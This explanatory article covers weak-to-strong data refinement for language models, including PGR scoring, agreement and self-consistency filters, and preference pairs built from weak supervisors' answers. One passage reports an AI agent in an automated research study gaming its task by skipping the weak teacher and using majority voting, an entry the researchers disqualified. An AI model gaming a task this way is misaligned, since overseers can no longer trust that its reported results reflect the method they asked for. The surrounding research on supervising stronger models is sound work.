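# Weak-to-strong data refinement: how a stronger model improves its own training data with a weaker supervisor's help

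## Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

Weak-to-strong data refinement is a family of methods for training a capable language model (the strong model) when the only guidance comes from a weak supervisor, which is either a less capable model or a person without the time or skill to answer reliably. The strong model helps to correct this guidance by writing alternative answers. The weak supervisor helps to decide which answers to keep, and developers train the strong model on the result, often several times.

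Developers usually start by pretraining a language model on a very large body of text. This gives the model a good deal of knowledge, but the model doesn't reliably apply it to a given task, so they train it further on examples of good answers. Those answers normally come from ground truth (answers known to be correct) or from another model that is better at the task. Training on a weaker model's answers is meant for tasks where neither source exists. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run.

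Training on a weaker model's answers may still work, because the strong model may already have the ability that the task needs. A model that can write the code may also have information about whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which existing skill the task calls for, rather than teach a new one. But the strong model could instead copy the supervisor, including its mistakes, and the training directly rewards this. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, designed an experiment to measure how much each of these happens.

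### The standard experiment

The experiment uses a task with ground-truth answers but withholds them from the strong model. A small model stands in for the fallible human.

1. Researchers split a set of questions with known answers into two halves and train the small model on the first half. Its accuracy on separate test questions is the weak floor.
2. The small model, now the weak supervisor, answers the questions in the second half. Its answers, right and wrong alike, are the weak labels.
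3. Researchers train the strong model on the second half, using the weak labels as if they were correct, and test it.
4. They train a fresh copy of the strong model on the ground truth for the same questions. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) applied the design to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, with 7,000 questions in each half. The split matters because a supervisor would look better than it is if it labelled the questions it had trained on.

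The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on weak labels}-\text{weak floor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak floor}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the supervisor gets 50% of the test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on ground truth. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on weak labels, PGR is (65 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.5. At 45%, PGR would be about −0.17, because the strong model does worse than its supervisor. At 83%, it would be 1.1, because the ceiling is only a reference point and a good method can exceed it. The ratio becomes noisy when the floor and ceiling are close.

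PGR measures gains from the supervisor's accuracy, which can make a method look better than it is. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports "recovery", which measures gains from the strong model's accuracy before any training. In one of its comparisons, the supervisor averaged 43.1% on five question-answering benchmarks. The strong model scored 73.8% untrained, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on ground truth. Recovery is therefore 12%, while PGR is 0.83 because it also counts the strong model's existing lead over the supervisor. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some strong models trained with very weak supervisors scored below the same model without training.

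### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks (recast as yes-or-no questions), chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer). On the language benchmarks, plain training on weak labels typically recovered about half of the gap between GPT-4 and a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In chess, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were similar in size. In reward modelling, it was usually around 0.1, which is discouraging because this task is the closest to how companies align chatbots.

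The strong model outperforms its supervisor but also picks up some of the supervisor's faults. With unlimited data, it should in principle learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would bring PGR to zero. Something similar happened in reward modelling. When the gap between the two models was wide, accuracy against ground truth often rose at first, then began to fall before the strong model had finished its first pass through the data. The model was overfitting to the weak labels, learning the supervisor's characteristic mistakes along with the task, without having memorised particular examples. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but that moment could be found only by checking the ground truth.

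The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) compares two worlds in a simplified mathematical case where the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in the world where the supervisor's large errors point in a direction the student cannot represent, because the student filters them out. It is 6 in the other world, where the student inherits them. The result as it stands applies to linear learners, not to fine-tuning a large language model, but it is enough to rule out judging a supervisor by accuracy alone.

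Burns and colleagues had a partial remedy, an auxiliary confidence loss. In place of the weak label, the strong model trains towards a blend:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{weak label}+\alpha\cdot\text{the strong model's own yes-or-no verdict}$$

The weight α rose from zero to 0.75 for the largest models, so most of the target eventually came from the strong model. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the method raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It can be read as an early form of label refinement, in which the strong model's own answers replace the weak labels. But the method needs a fixed set of labels, and Yang and colleagues point out that it does not extend naturally to tasks where the answer is a written-out solution. For those tasks, later researchers edited the data instead.

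Researchers still run this experiment, now with newer models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the phenomenon a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on small Qwen models. Their best PGR at predicting chat preferences was 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same task, but one of the agents' best methods brought no significant gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model.

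### Learning from answers and from pairs

Most of the schemes rest on two ways of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler. Given a dataset D of questions x with answers y, it adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p(y\mid x)$$

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, built up one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The loss falls as the answers in D become more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether y is correct. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, call this a usually neglected assumption, that every next token is a noise-free target. With plain SFT, protection against bad labels has to come from the choice of what goes into D.

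Self-consistency is widely used to help make that choice. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to answer questions, not to train models. The model generates many solutions to the same problem, with some randomness, and the method selects the most common final answer. The rationale is that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different wrong answers. On GSM8K, with 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

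Self-consistency, the share of solutions that give the most common answer, measures the model's confidence. If 8 of 10 solutions end in "4.2", self-consistency is 0.8. The method needs no labels, but it works only when final answers are easy to compare, such as numbers rather than essays. It also misses consistent errors. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, self-consistency will be high even though the answer is wrong.

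Preference optimisation, the other way of training, uses pairs. Each item consists of a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss, averaged over all pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

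Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the start of training (normally the model after SFT), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's, and it has the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. An older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the main model to maximise the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. DPO needs no reward model because, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, the reward can be written using the probabilities of the model that best solves this problem, plus a term that cancels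 when two answers to the same question are compared.

The number β controls how far training moves the model, with a larger β keeping it closer to its starting point. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, their relative odds have shifted fourfold. With β = 1, σ is then 0.8 and the pair has little more to contribute to training. With β = 0.1, reaching 0.8 requires the odds to shift by a factor of 4¹⁰, roughly a million.

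β is hard to set when supervision is unreliable. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) found that when a weak judge makes the comparisons, a small β leads the model to fit the judge's errors, and only a suitably large β gives any improvement. But a large β also keeps the model close to its starting point, which was itself trained on weak labels and has already learned the supervisor's mistakes.

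### The refinement loop

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but most of them follow the same cycle, and one pass through it is a refinement round:

1. The strong model writes answers to the training questions, either after a first round of SFT on weak labels or with a few weak labels in its prompt as examples.
2. A signal from the weak supervisor helps to select among these answers, or to compare them with the answers already in the dataset.
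3. Researchers build a new dataset from the outcome, either of single answers for SFT or of pairs for preference optimisation.
4. They train the strong model on the new dataset.
5. The improved model writes the next set of answers.

Step 4 hides a choice. DPO normally continues from the latest model, so each round builds on whatever the previous one left behind. In the SFT rounds of Yang and colleagues, training starts again each time from the original pretrained model, and a mistake from an earlier round can survive only by surviving in the data. (The supervisor can change between rounds as well: Burns and colleagues tried passing labels up through models of increasing size, which helped in chess.)

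The weak signal in step 2 takes several forms. The simplest is the weak label itself, which is the supervisor's answer. Yang and colleagues also use agreement, keeping a question for SFT only when the weak supervisor and the strong model reach the same final answer. Ye and colleagues use comparisons, in which a small model chooses between two answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add a small network that estimates whether the weak label is right from the supervisor's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). Training that network requires some questions with known answers, though these can come from a different dataset. A wrong weak label can also be useful as an example of an error to avoid. When the strong model is confident of a different answer, Yang and colleagues use the supervisor's solution as the rejected one in a preference pair.

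Distillation and self-training closely resemble this loop. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger teacher's outputs and should copy them as closely as possible. In this loop, a model that copied its weaker teacher perfectly would score a PGR of zero. In self-training, a model learns from its own answers without a supervisor. Yang and colleagues note that successful versions generally use ground truth to discard wrong answers, and that without it the gains are minimal or negative.

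Weak-to-strong refinement can easily become self-training without anyone noticing, because many refinement loops rely on self-consistency, which needs no supervisor. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the study with AI agents, describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. It skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer every time. The researchers disqualified the entry. A high PGR therefore does not by itself show that the weak supervisor contributed anything, and the natural check is to rerun the method without the supervisor. Yang and colleagues did this for their preference pairs on GSM8K. DPO raised accuracy by 3.57 points when the pairs included the weak supervisor's answers, but lowered it by 0.22 points when they contained only the strong model's own answers.

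## Choosing which answers to train on

The simplest way to protect SFT from wrong weak labels is to leave them out of the dataset, but researchers can't identify them directly without ground truth. They have mostly relied on two indirect signs that an answer is right: a second model reaches the same answer, or the weak model keeps reaching it when it solves the problem again. Both signs are fairly reliable on grade-school maths. On harder problems, filtering by them lets through many more errors and tends to remove difficult questions along with the wrong answers.

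### Keeping the questions where two models agree

The first stage of Yang and colleagues' method relies on agreement to choose training answers. Their strong model was Meta's Llama2-70b, and they tried three weak supervisors: Google's Gemma-2b, Meta's Llama2-7b and Mistral AI's Mistral-7b. They trained each supervisor on the first half of the questions as usual, then used the following procedure for the second half.

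1. The weak model writes a solution to every question, ending in a final answer.
2. The strong model, without any fine-tuning, answers the same questions after seeing four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt. The researchers draw the four at random and have no way to check them.
3. The researchers compare the two final answers to each question and discard the question if they differ.
4. They fine-tune the strong model on the questions that remain.

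Step 2 has a large effect. With no examples in its prompt, Llama2-70b solved only 18.35% of the GSM8K test questions, even when told to think step by step. With four solutions from Gemma-2b in the prompt, it solved 56.48%. Gemma-2b solved only 25.17%, so on average about three of its four examples will be wrong. Presumably the strong model can already do the arithmetic, and the examples help by showing what kind of task this is and how to set out a solution.

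After step 3, each remaining question has two solutions with the same final answer, one from each model. This gives three possible training sets: the weak model's solutions, the strong model's solutions, and both together. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the strong model on each.

An optional second round repeats the comparison with two trained copies of the strong model, Llama2-70b. One has learned from the weak model's solutions and the other from the strong model's. Both answer all the original questions again, with no examples in the prompt. The researchers keep the questions where the copies agree, and train the original strong model afresh on the copies' solutions. They reason that a match is still informative because the copies learned from different text. But the weak model no longer answers any questions, and comparing two versions of the same model makes shared errors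 more likely.

Yang and colleagues warn that another round can lower accuracy if the data are too poor or the model overfits. They ran two rounds on GSM8K but only one on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, because so many of the agreed answers there were wrong.

### How much the filtering achieved

The GSM8K results for two of the supervisors separate the effects of the different steps.

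| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Gemma-2b as supervisor | Llama2-7b as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 25.17 | 33.81 |
| Strong model trained on all weak solutions | 29.04 | 42.38 |
| Trained on weak solutions to agreed questions | 42.91 | 53.68 |
| Four weak examples in the prompt, no training | 56.48 | 59.06 |
| Trained on all of its own solutions | 58.61 | 59.14 |
| Trained on its own solutions to agreed questions | 59.21 | 61.71 |
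| The same, after a second round | 60.12 | 63.76 |
| Strong ceiling | 71.95 | 71.95 |

With Gemma-2b as supervisor, Llama2-70b barely outperformed the supervisor when trained on all the weak labels. Training on the best refined dataset brought it to 60.12%, a gain of 31 points that raised PGR from 0.08 to about 0.75. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing the weak model's solutions with the strong model's. Llama2-70b reached 58.61% when it trained on its own solutions to all 7,000 questions, with no filter. Keeping only the agreed questions added 0.60 points, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions, which is well within chance variation.

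The filter helped more when the supervisor was better. When the strong model trained on its own solutions, filtering them raised accuracy by 2.57 points with Llama2-7b as the supervisor and by 3.11 points with Mistral-7b. The gains were much larger when the strong model trained on the weaker model's solutions, which contained more errors. With Gemma-2b, filtering raised accuracy by almost 14 points, from 29.04% to 42.91%.

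Yang and colleagues compared the agreement filter with a perfect one, which keeps exactly the weak solutions whose final answers match ground truth. Training on the perfectly filtered solutions gave 46.40% with Gemma-2b as the supervisor and 54.21% with Llama2-7b. The agreement filter came within 3.5 points of the first figure and about half a point of the second, so on GSM8K agreement is almost as good as ground truth for selecting usable weak labels. Between 88% and 92% of the agreed answers were correct, depending on the supervisor.

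Even the perfect filter leaves accuracy far below the ceiling, because it can keep only the questions that the weak model got right, and Gemma-2b gets about three in four wrong. Answers to the questions that the weak model can't solve have to come from another source.

Another comparison suggests that correctness isn't all that matters in a training answer. The weak and strong models' solutions to the agreed questions give the same final answers, and their reasoning is about equally sound. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check samples of it, and with Gemma-2b as supervisor, it found 73.1% of the weak solutions and 73.8% of the strong model's free of errors. Yet training on the weak solutions gave 42.91%, while training on the strong model's own gave 59.21%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from solutions that resemble what they would have written themselves.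 The check also shows a weakness of comparing only final answers. About 88% of the agreed answers were right, but a smaller share of the solutions were free of errors, so a fair number reached the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning.

With Gemma-2b as supervisor, training on both kinds of solution gave 56.03% accuracy after two rounds, below the 60.12% from training on the strong model's solutions alone. But when the model had ten attempts at each question, at least one was right for 85.14% of questions after training on both kinds, compared with 80.14% after training on the strong model's solutions alone. Training on two solutions to each question seems to make the model try more varied approaches. Yang and colleagues therefore chose this version as the starting point for their second stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

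### What changed on harder problems

On MATH, training on all of Gemma-2b's labels gave 10.0% accuracy, below the weak floor of 11.6%. The test set has only 500 questions, so the difference is eight questions and could be chance. But the 6,000 weak labels clearly brought no improvement over the supervisor.

About nine in ten of those labels were wrong. Gemma-2b had answered only 644 of the 6,000 training questions correctly, and when Yang and colleagues used ground truth to select those 644 solutions and trained the strong model on them alone, it reached 15.6%. The other 5,356 solutions therefore made the strong model worse. This is a simple form of overfitting to weak labels, in which the strong model learns from solutions that end in wrong answers.

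Selecting answers by agreement worked much less well on MATH than on GSM8K. The two models gave the same answer to only 448 of the 6,000 questions. Training on these gave 11.0% accuracy with the weak model's solutions, 11.4% with the strong model's and 13.2% with both. Yang and colleagues judged this too little data, so they added randomly chosen questions on which the models had disagreed to bring the set to 1,000. Training on the strong model's solutions to this larger set raised accuracy to 15.6%, their best first-stage result on MATH with Gemma-2b.

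More than half of the best dataset consisted of questions that the filter had rejected. Only 30.4% of the weak answers in the dataset were correct. Even if all the added answers were wrong, at most 304 of the 448 agreed answers (68%) were right. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the share was 46%.

Yang and colleagues also tried a newer pair of models on OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems from several subjects. Llama3-8b-instruct, a finished chat model, supervised the larger Llama3-70b, which had only been pretrained. The agreement filter kept 746 of 6,020 questions. Training on all the weak labels gave 12.46% accuracy, while training on only the weak solutions to the 746 questions gave 12.78%, and a second round raised this to 13.10%. On the 313 test questions, these scores correspond to 39, 40 and 41 correct answers. Yang and colleagues count this as an improvement with much less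 data, which is fair, but a gain of one or two questions is very little evidence of better accuracy.

The strong model's own solutions were the worse choice on OlympicArena. Training on them gave 9.58% in the first round and 11.50% in the second. With four weak examples in its prompt, Llama3-70b scored 8.63%, below its supervisor's 11.82%. Replacing weak solutions with the strong model's own helps only if the strong model's are better, which may not be the case for a model that has not yet learned to present its answers.

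The GSM8K figures also call for caution because Llama2-70b started much lower than Llama3-70b and so had far more room to improve. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that examples in the prompt already brought out most of Llama3-70b's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that further training helped little or did harm.

### Why agreement helps, and when it fails

Yang and colleagues argue that an answer to an open-ended question is more likely to be right if two models with different training both reach it. As with self-consistency, the reasoning is that two models must agree if they are both right but will often differ if they are both wrong.

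How far this helps depends on three numbers. Let w and s be the shares of questions that the weak and strong models get right, and let c be the chance that their answers coincide when both are wrong. If the models succeed and fail independently, the share of agreed answers that are correct is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{ws}{ws+c\,(1-w)(1-s)}$$

In a hypothetical example, the weak model is right 25% of the time and the strong model 56%, close to the accuracy of Gemma-2b and the prompted Llama2-70b on GSM8K. Out of 1,000 questions, both models are right on 140 and both are wrong on 330. If the two wrong answers match 5% of the time, about 16 or 17 wrong answers pass the filter with the 140 right ones, and 89% of the agreed answers are correct. This is much better than either model alone. If the two wrong answers match 50% of the time, 165 wrong answers pass, and only 46% of the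 agreed answers are correct, which is worse than using the strong model's answers without a filter.

The number of questions on which the models agree also nearly doubles, from about 157 to 305. This increase comes from errors that the models share, but a researcher without ground truth might take it as a good sign.

Independence is a simplification, since a question that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. Suppose both models are right on 200 questions instead of 140, with their accuracies unchanged, so that both are wrong on 390. The agreed answers are then 91% correct if the wrong answers coincide 5% of the time, and 51% correct if they coincide half the time. Overlap in which questions the models get right therefore changes the result only slightly, while c, the rate at which their wrong answers coincide, has a much larger effect.

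The format of the task strongly affects c. A maths problem with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one, so two wrong answers always match and c is 1. Agreement can still help on yes-or-no questions, but only if both models are reasonably accurate. For example, if two independent models are right 70% and 80% of the time, they would be right on about 90% of the questions where they agree.

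Multiple-choice questions are in between, and their measured values of c are high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

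With these values of c and the accuracies used above, the formula gives 50%, 41% and 33% as the share of agreed answers that are correct. These figures are again only illustrative, because the models in those studies had different accuracies and attractive wrong options make two models more likely to give the same wrong answer. But they suggest that the good results on GSM8K depend heavily on the kind of answer the task requires.

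Coincidence may also become more common as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even if they come from different companies and have different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern among 130 models. It also found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the strong model gained more from weak-to-strong training when its mistakes were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. These experiments did not use an agreement filter, and a correlation doesn't establish the cause. Still, a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the strong model is less useful, both for supplying labels and for helping to check them.

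Choosing a weak supervisor from a different model family may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether fixed claims were true or false. In one comparison, which used judgements read from the models' internal activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

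The explanation is that shared errors depend on two things, how closely the models' errors overlap and how many errors each model makes. In the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

$$P(\text{both accept a false claim})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A modest fall in ρ helps little if the error rates stay the same, and a supervisor from another family may well have a higher error rate. Yang and colleagues' first-stage data fit this, though they cover only three supervisors. On GSM8K, the share of agreed answers that were correct was 88% with Gemma-2b, 90% with Llama2-7b and 92% with Mistral-7b. The supervisors' own accuracies follow the same order, and Llama2-7b did not do noticeably worse despite belonging to the same family as the strong model.

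Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no ground truth. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For the worst pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on the truth.

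Researchers have since used the same idea outside SFT. *SwS* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that generates new problems in areas where a model is weak, and tests a version in which a generally weaker teacher supplies the reference answers. This version removes problems on which the student and teacher consistently disagree, and keeps those where the teacher seems reliable but the student struggles. The student improved even though it was already better than its teacher on most of the tests. Keeping problems that the student sometimes fails is a sensible addition, since perfect agreement on a problem suggests that the student has little left to learn from it.

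### Keeping the answers the weak model is sure of

Checking for agreement requires answers from two models, but Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) begin with the weak model alone in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* The weak model writes ten solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The researchers keep the question only if self-consistency, the share of solutions that give that answer, reaches a chosen threshold.

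They used the same training questions as Yang and colleagues but newer models. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B Chat supervised Deepseek 67B. Both supervisors were chat models used as released, while the strong models had only been pretrained.

A higher threshold gave more accurate labels, but the strong model's accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell. For Llama 3 on MATH, training on all weak labels gave 27.2% accuracy. A threshold of 70% raised this to 34.4%, and a threshold of 90% gave 32.6%. With a threshold of 100%, which keeps a question only if all ten solutions agree, accuracy dropped to 22.6%, below its supervisor's 23.8%.

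Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to which questions survive the filter. MATH grades its problems from 1 (easiest) to 5, and the average difficulty of the remaining questions dropped from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 with the strictest one. Some topics also became much rarer, with counting and probability going from 10.79% of the questions to 4.31%. The weak model is most consistent on questions it finds easy, so a strict filter removes hard questions along with wrong labels. The strong model then trains on problems that are unlike many of those in the test.

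A stricter threshold also leaves fewer questions. Because the dataset becomes both smaller and easier, the comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from each change.

Shi and colleagues connect this to a theory that divides weak-to-strong gains into two parts. The strong model can correct the supervisor's errors on questions that have labels, and extend what it learns to questions where the supervisor is unsure. Filtering helps correction because fewer of the remaining labels are wrong. But extension depends on the labelled questions being similar to the rest, and a strict filter makes them less similar.

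The best threshold depends on the task. On GSM8K, Llama 3 scored between 80.06% and 80.28% at every threshold from 60% to 90%, so the choice hardly mattered. On MATH, Deepseek did best with a threshold of 30%, where three matching solutions out of ten were enough. It scored 21.2% at that threshold and only 12.0% at 90%. The Deepseek supervisor answered 11.4% of the MATH test questions correctly, so a high threshold would leave very little to train on.

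The solutions also need to include the reasoning. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 on GSM8K answers without the working, it scored 13.64%, slightly below the 14.6% of a supervisor that also answered without working. They argue that worked steps show the strong model how to break a problem down, and that part of a solution can be useful even when its final answer is wrong.

### Bringing the hard questions back

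The second stage of Shi and colleagues' method is meant to recover the questions that the filter removed. By then the strong model has learned from the weak model's more reliable answers and usually outperforms it, so it may be able to solve some questions that the weak model could not.

1. The fine-tuned strong model writes several solutions to each discarded question.
2. The researchers apply a new self-consistency threshold, this time to the strong model's answers.
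3. Questions that pass return to the dataset with the strong model's solutions.
4. The original strong model trains afresh on the combined dataset.

In the final dataset, solutions to the easier questions come mostly from the weak model, and solutions to the harder ones come mostly from the strong model. According to Shi and colleagues, the mix of difficulty and topics is again close to that of the original questions.

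The table gives the accuracy after each stage, with the best threshold in each case.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | Deepseek, GSM8K | Deepseek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 74.80 | 23.8 | 48.36 | 11.4 |
| All weak labels | 75.20 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
| After the first stage | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 21.2 |
| After the second stage | 81.50 | 35.2 | 72.94 | 21.8 |
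| Strong ceiling | 80.36 | 33.2 | 75.66 | 19.6 |

The paper's main text gives the wrong accuracy for Llama 3 trained on all weak labels for MATH. It reports 18.2%, which would make the total improvement 17 points. But it also reports a PGR of 36.17% for the same model, which implies an accuracy of 27.2%, given a floor of 23.8% and a ceiling of 33.2%. The paper's detailed results also give 27.2%, so the total improvement is 8 points.

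The improvement looks more dramatic in PGR than in accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 3's PGR rises from 7% to 120%. But its floor and ceiling are only 5.56 points apart, so each point of accuracy changes PGR by 18 percentage points. Accuracy rises by 6.3 points, which is still a good improvement.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. On MATH, the second stage added 0.8 points for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Deepseek, or four and three questions out of 500. Shi and colleagues write that the second stage improves performance consistently across thresholds. This holds for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where all 16 combinations of thresholds they tried did better than the first stage alone, but on MATH the same model did worse in 11 of 15 combinations. With the best first-stage dataset, which gave 34.4% on MATH, four of the five second-stage thresholds lowered accuracy, in one case to 32.2%.

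The figures in the table are for the combinations that scored best on the test questions. Someone without ground truth could not choose thresholds this way, and a poor choice would lower performance by more than the second stage usually raises it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold varies a good deal between tasks, and leave automatic selection to future work.

The evidence for the second stage is somewhat stronger in a larger test. Shi and colleagues retested the Deepseek models on 5,000 MATH questions instead of 500. The version that had scored 21.2% after the first stage now scored 19.96%, just under the ceiling of 20.12%. The second-stage version that did best on the smaller test now scored 20.9%. So the first stage alone no longer beat training on ground truth, but the second stage still did by a small margin, and its lead over the first stage grew slightly.

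The second filter is important. When the researchers returned all the discarded questions with the strong model's answers, regardless of how self-consistent the model was, Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K fell in three of four cases and stayed the same in the other. With the filter, accuracy rose in all four, by 0.68 to 1.90 points.

They also tried a third pass with Deepseek, using the second-stage model to answer the questions that were still missing. At the best thresholds, accuracy rose from 72.94% to 73.77% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH. At the other thresholds they tried, it fell slightly. Outside maths, the whole method had smaller effects. On SciQ, a set of science questions that the researchers turned into yes-or-no form, Qwen-14B scored 88.6% after training on all weak labels, 89.4% after the first stage and 89.7% after the second.

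A more basic weakness of the second stage is that it doesn't use the weak model. The only evidence for an answer is that the strong model keeps giving it. In terms of the earlier calculation, repeated solutions from one model are like answers from two models with very similar faults.

Two studies suggest that models often repeat the same wrong answer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied the wording or presentation of questions and found that 60% of incorrect answers had a consistency of at least 0.8. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, took 50 samples per question and found high self-consistency on 77% of the entries for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model was wrong on 48% of those highly consistent entries. A consistency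 threshold that is safe on GSM8K would let many errors into a dataset of questions like these.

Training on such answers can also make the errors harder to remove. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) tested fine-tuning on majority answers to questions about figures. On types of figure where the majority answer was already wrong, the model became more consistent in its wrong answers, though the size of the effect varied between runs. A later round that filters by self-consistency would then be even more likely to accept those answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that refinement does not remove all of the error in weak labels.

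Some researchers train a separate predictor of correctness instead of relying on agreement or repetition. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the strong model to predict which questions it can answer, then use its own labels for those and weak labels for the rest. The filter from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which judges weak labels from the supervisor's internal activations, also favours easier questions, but training on the labels it keeps often works as well as training on ground truth, so an easier dataset is not always worse. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, moderate filtering nearly always helped on maths. The serious losses came when the threshold required the weak model to be almost certain.

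## Learning from the weak model's errors with preference pairs

Filtering discards wrong weak labels so that the strong model doesn't learn from them. In the second stage of their method, Yang and colleagues use these labels as examples of what to avoid. Preference optimisation needs a rejected answer for every preferred one, and a weak supervisor produces plenty of answers to reject. The researchers use the strong model, improved by the first stage, to identify them.

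### Building the pairs

Preference training starts from the strong model trained on both its own and the weak model's solutions, because its answers are more varied and include wrong solutions as well as right ones. When Llama2-7b was the supervisor, this model wrote ten nearly identical solutions to only 8% of GSM8K questions, compared with 37% for the version trained on the strong model's solutions alone.

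The procedure covers all the original training questions, including those that the first stage discarded:

1. The strong model writes n solutions to the question, with some randomness. Yang and colleagues used n = 10.
2. The researchers find the most common final answer and calculate self-consistency, its share of the n solutions. If this is below a threshold τ, which they set at 0.6, they discard the question.
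3. If the question passes, they treat the most common answer as correct.
4. If the weak model reached the same answer, its solution becomes the preferred member of the pair. The rejected member is a random choice from the strong model's solutions that ended differently.
5. If the weak model reached a different answer, its solution becomes the rejected member. The preferred member is a random choice from the strong model's solutions that gave the most common answer.
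6. The strong model trains on the resulting pairs.

Suppose 8 of the 10 solutions end in "4.2", which is enough to pass the threshold. If the weak model also answered "4.2", its solution is preferred to one of the two solutions with a different answer. If it answered "3.9", its solution is rejected in favour of one of the eight. The question would produce no pair if only five solutions had agreed, or if all ten had agreed and the weak model had too, because then there would be nothing to reject.

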